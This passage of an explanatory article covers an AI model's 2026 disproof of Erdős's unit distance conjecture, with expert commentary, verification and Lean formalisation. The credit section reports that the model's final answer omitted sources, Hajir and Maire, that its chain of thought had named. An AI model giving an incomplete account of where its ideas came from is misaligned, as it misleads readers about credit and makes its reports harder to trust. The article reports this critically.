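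- It had tried to choose the split primes before the base field, which made the discriminant too large. By page 57 it had reversed the order, so that large split primes affected only the denominator.

On page 60 the model found that the quadratic gain from the split primes outgrows the loss from the class number. The summary calls this "the decisive inequality". The tower on these pages still starts from a real quadratic field and uses 2-power extensions. The final answer uses the cubic field and 3-power extensions instead.

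### Why nobody had found it

Bloom gives four conditions that a mathematician would have had to meet to find the construction:

1. They would have to spend significant time on the unit distance conjecture.
2. They would have to try seriously to disprove it, against Erdős's often repeated opinion.
3. They would have to believe that other number fields could improve on the grid, and be willing to spend a lot of time exploring them.
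4. They would have to know enough class field theory to recognise that existing theorems provide the towers.

Somebody could plausibly have met any one of these conditions, but few people would have met all four. The result surprised Bloom, but less so when he learned that it was a counterexample, and less still when he learned that it generalises Erdős's grid. In April 2026 he had put the problem on a list of his top ten Erdős problems, partly to show that not all Erdős problems were easy.

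Jacob Tsimerman came close to meeting the conditions, since he had looked for a counterexample in number fields of bounded degree. He explains that increasing the degree puts people off because they have to decide how large the primes and the window should be, whether to take large products, and how much splitting to require. More splitting makes the fields harder to find. Working through such combinations takes a long time and often leads nowhere. Tsimerman suggests that AI systems may have an advantage because they can keep going for longer without being overwhelmed. He also warns that it is always tempting to call an idea obvious once the proof is finished.

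Wood is more confident about what people could have done. She believes that if the companion paper's authors, or a group with similar expertise, had set out to find a counterexample a month earlier, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the AI's proof. But nobody had a reason to assemble such a group or ask it for a counterexample. Sawin and others improved the construction quickly, which fits her view, but this is weak evidence because they already knew which approach worked.

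Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof roughly by 2^k + t, where k is the length in bits of a series of hints given to experts and t is the time they then need to reconstruct the proof. For the unit distance problem, the hints might begin with "look for a counterexample" and then suggest generalising Erdős's grid. Sawin proposed a further hint, to let the degree of the fields grow while keeping the norms of the prime ideals bounded, but thought that even then the rest of the proof would probably still be more than an exercise.

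The hint to look for a counterexample takes only one bit to state, since the alternative is to look for a proof. Gowers counts it as more than one bit because he, like most people, thought the conjecture was very likely true. He still guesses that the hints needed would be fairly short in total, and much shorter than those for Guth and Katz's theorem on distinct distances. He admits this is a hunch, and nobody has measured either length. When he first heard the news, he spent an evening mistakenly believing that the AI had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, which he could more easily imagine a computer reaching by trying many things.

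Shankar puts more weight on originality. He notes that most of the chain of thought consists of attempts to find a counterexample to a bound that most experts believed. To him, this suggests good intuition, a willingness to try long shots, or a predisposition to attempt constructions. He concludes that current AI models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out.

The history of these ideas supports Shankar's claim about their combination, but not about the individual ideas. The towers and the pigeonhole argument were already in the literature, and the chain of thought mentions several of the relevant authors. Using these tools on a problem about the plane was new, and the model arrived at this use after many failed attempts rather than by recalling a known result.

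Daniel Litt, who works in algebraic and arithmetic geometry, compares the disproof with Zeev Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, two short, clever solutions to other well-known problems. He suspects that such problems stay open because specialists settle on a wrong belief or don't know the area of mathematics needed to solve them.

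In May 2026, OpenAI described the disproof as the first time an AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a subfield of mathematics. Gowers called it a milestone and wrote that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) described solutions to Erdős's problems as AI's greatest mathematical successes. AI models have since solved much more famous problems.

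### Credit for earlier work

Wood objects that OpenAI's paper does not properly cite the earlier literature. If a human author had left out these references, colleagues would assume the author had found the ideas independently. That assumption doesn't hold for a language model, which is in some sense familiar with all the earlier work.

The published documents partly support her account. The chain of thought mentions Hajir and Maire several times as a likely source for the towers. The model's final answer does not name them and refers only to "a standard form of the Golod-Shafarevich argument with prescribed splitting". The edited paper credits Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna in a remark, but its reference list still omits Ellenberg and Venkatesh, Lenstra, and Litsyn and Tsfasman.

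Wang raises a different concern, asking whether Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna expected an AI to use their papers to produce headline results, possibly with large financial consequences, and whether mathematicians who post their work freely also mean it to be free for AI. In *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails*, Hulick (2026) likewise accepts the result as correct but sees it as a challenge to mathematical norms about checking proofs, crediting ideas and keeping research open to everyone.

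### How mathematicians checked the proof

Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney of OpenAI asked Litt to check the proof because he knew the theory of infinite class field towers. He soon convinced himself that it was correct. According to Wang, the verification went smoothly because the argument is short, taking only a few pages for readers who have had a graduate course or two in algebraic number theory. He thinks people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer proof.

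Nine people wrote the companion paper, but their roles differed. Gowers, for example, states that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail. The paper gives its own complete proof, with a simpler tower and a single split prime. Bloom confirms that the AI's original proof was completely valid, but adds that people at OpenAI and elsewhere improved it significantly. Since then, Sawin, Tao and others have written versions that replace individual steps, so the theorem no longer depends on the original text.

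### Formal proofs in Lean

Lean is a computer program that checks every step of a proof, but only for the theorem as someone has stated it in Lean's language. Two theorems are involved here, and their status differs.

Alpöge's weaker theorem refutes only the strong form of the conjecture. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* contains a complete Lean proof of this theorem, with no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Three AI systems (Anthropic's Claude, Harmonic's Aristotle and OpenAI's Codex) produced the proof in one working day, June 11, 2026. Alpöge's fields have explicit generators, so the proof avoids infinite towers.

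A separate check guards against proving the wrong statement. A short file states the theorem using only Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematical library, and a program called comparator confirms that the long proof establishes exactly this statement. A small slip in the statement could make the theorem trivial. For example, Lean's default distance on pairs of real numbers is the larger of the two coordinate differences, and under that distance n points can have n²/4 pairs at distance 1. Morrison therefore specifies the Euclidean distance in a formal statement of OpenAI's theorem.

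OpenAI's theorem, with a fixed exponent gain δ, is harder to formalise because its proof needs infinite towers. The collection of Lean challenges that includes Morrison's statement still listed it as unsolved on June 12, 2026. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover* describes how the company used an agentic system of the same name to formalise the disproof in Lean 4, following OpenAI's result. The formalisation in *Beyond the Library* still takes the two theorems behind the infinite tower from earlier work, but number theorists have relied on both since the 1960s.
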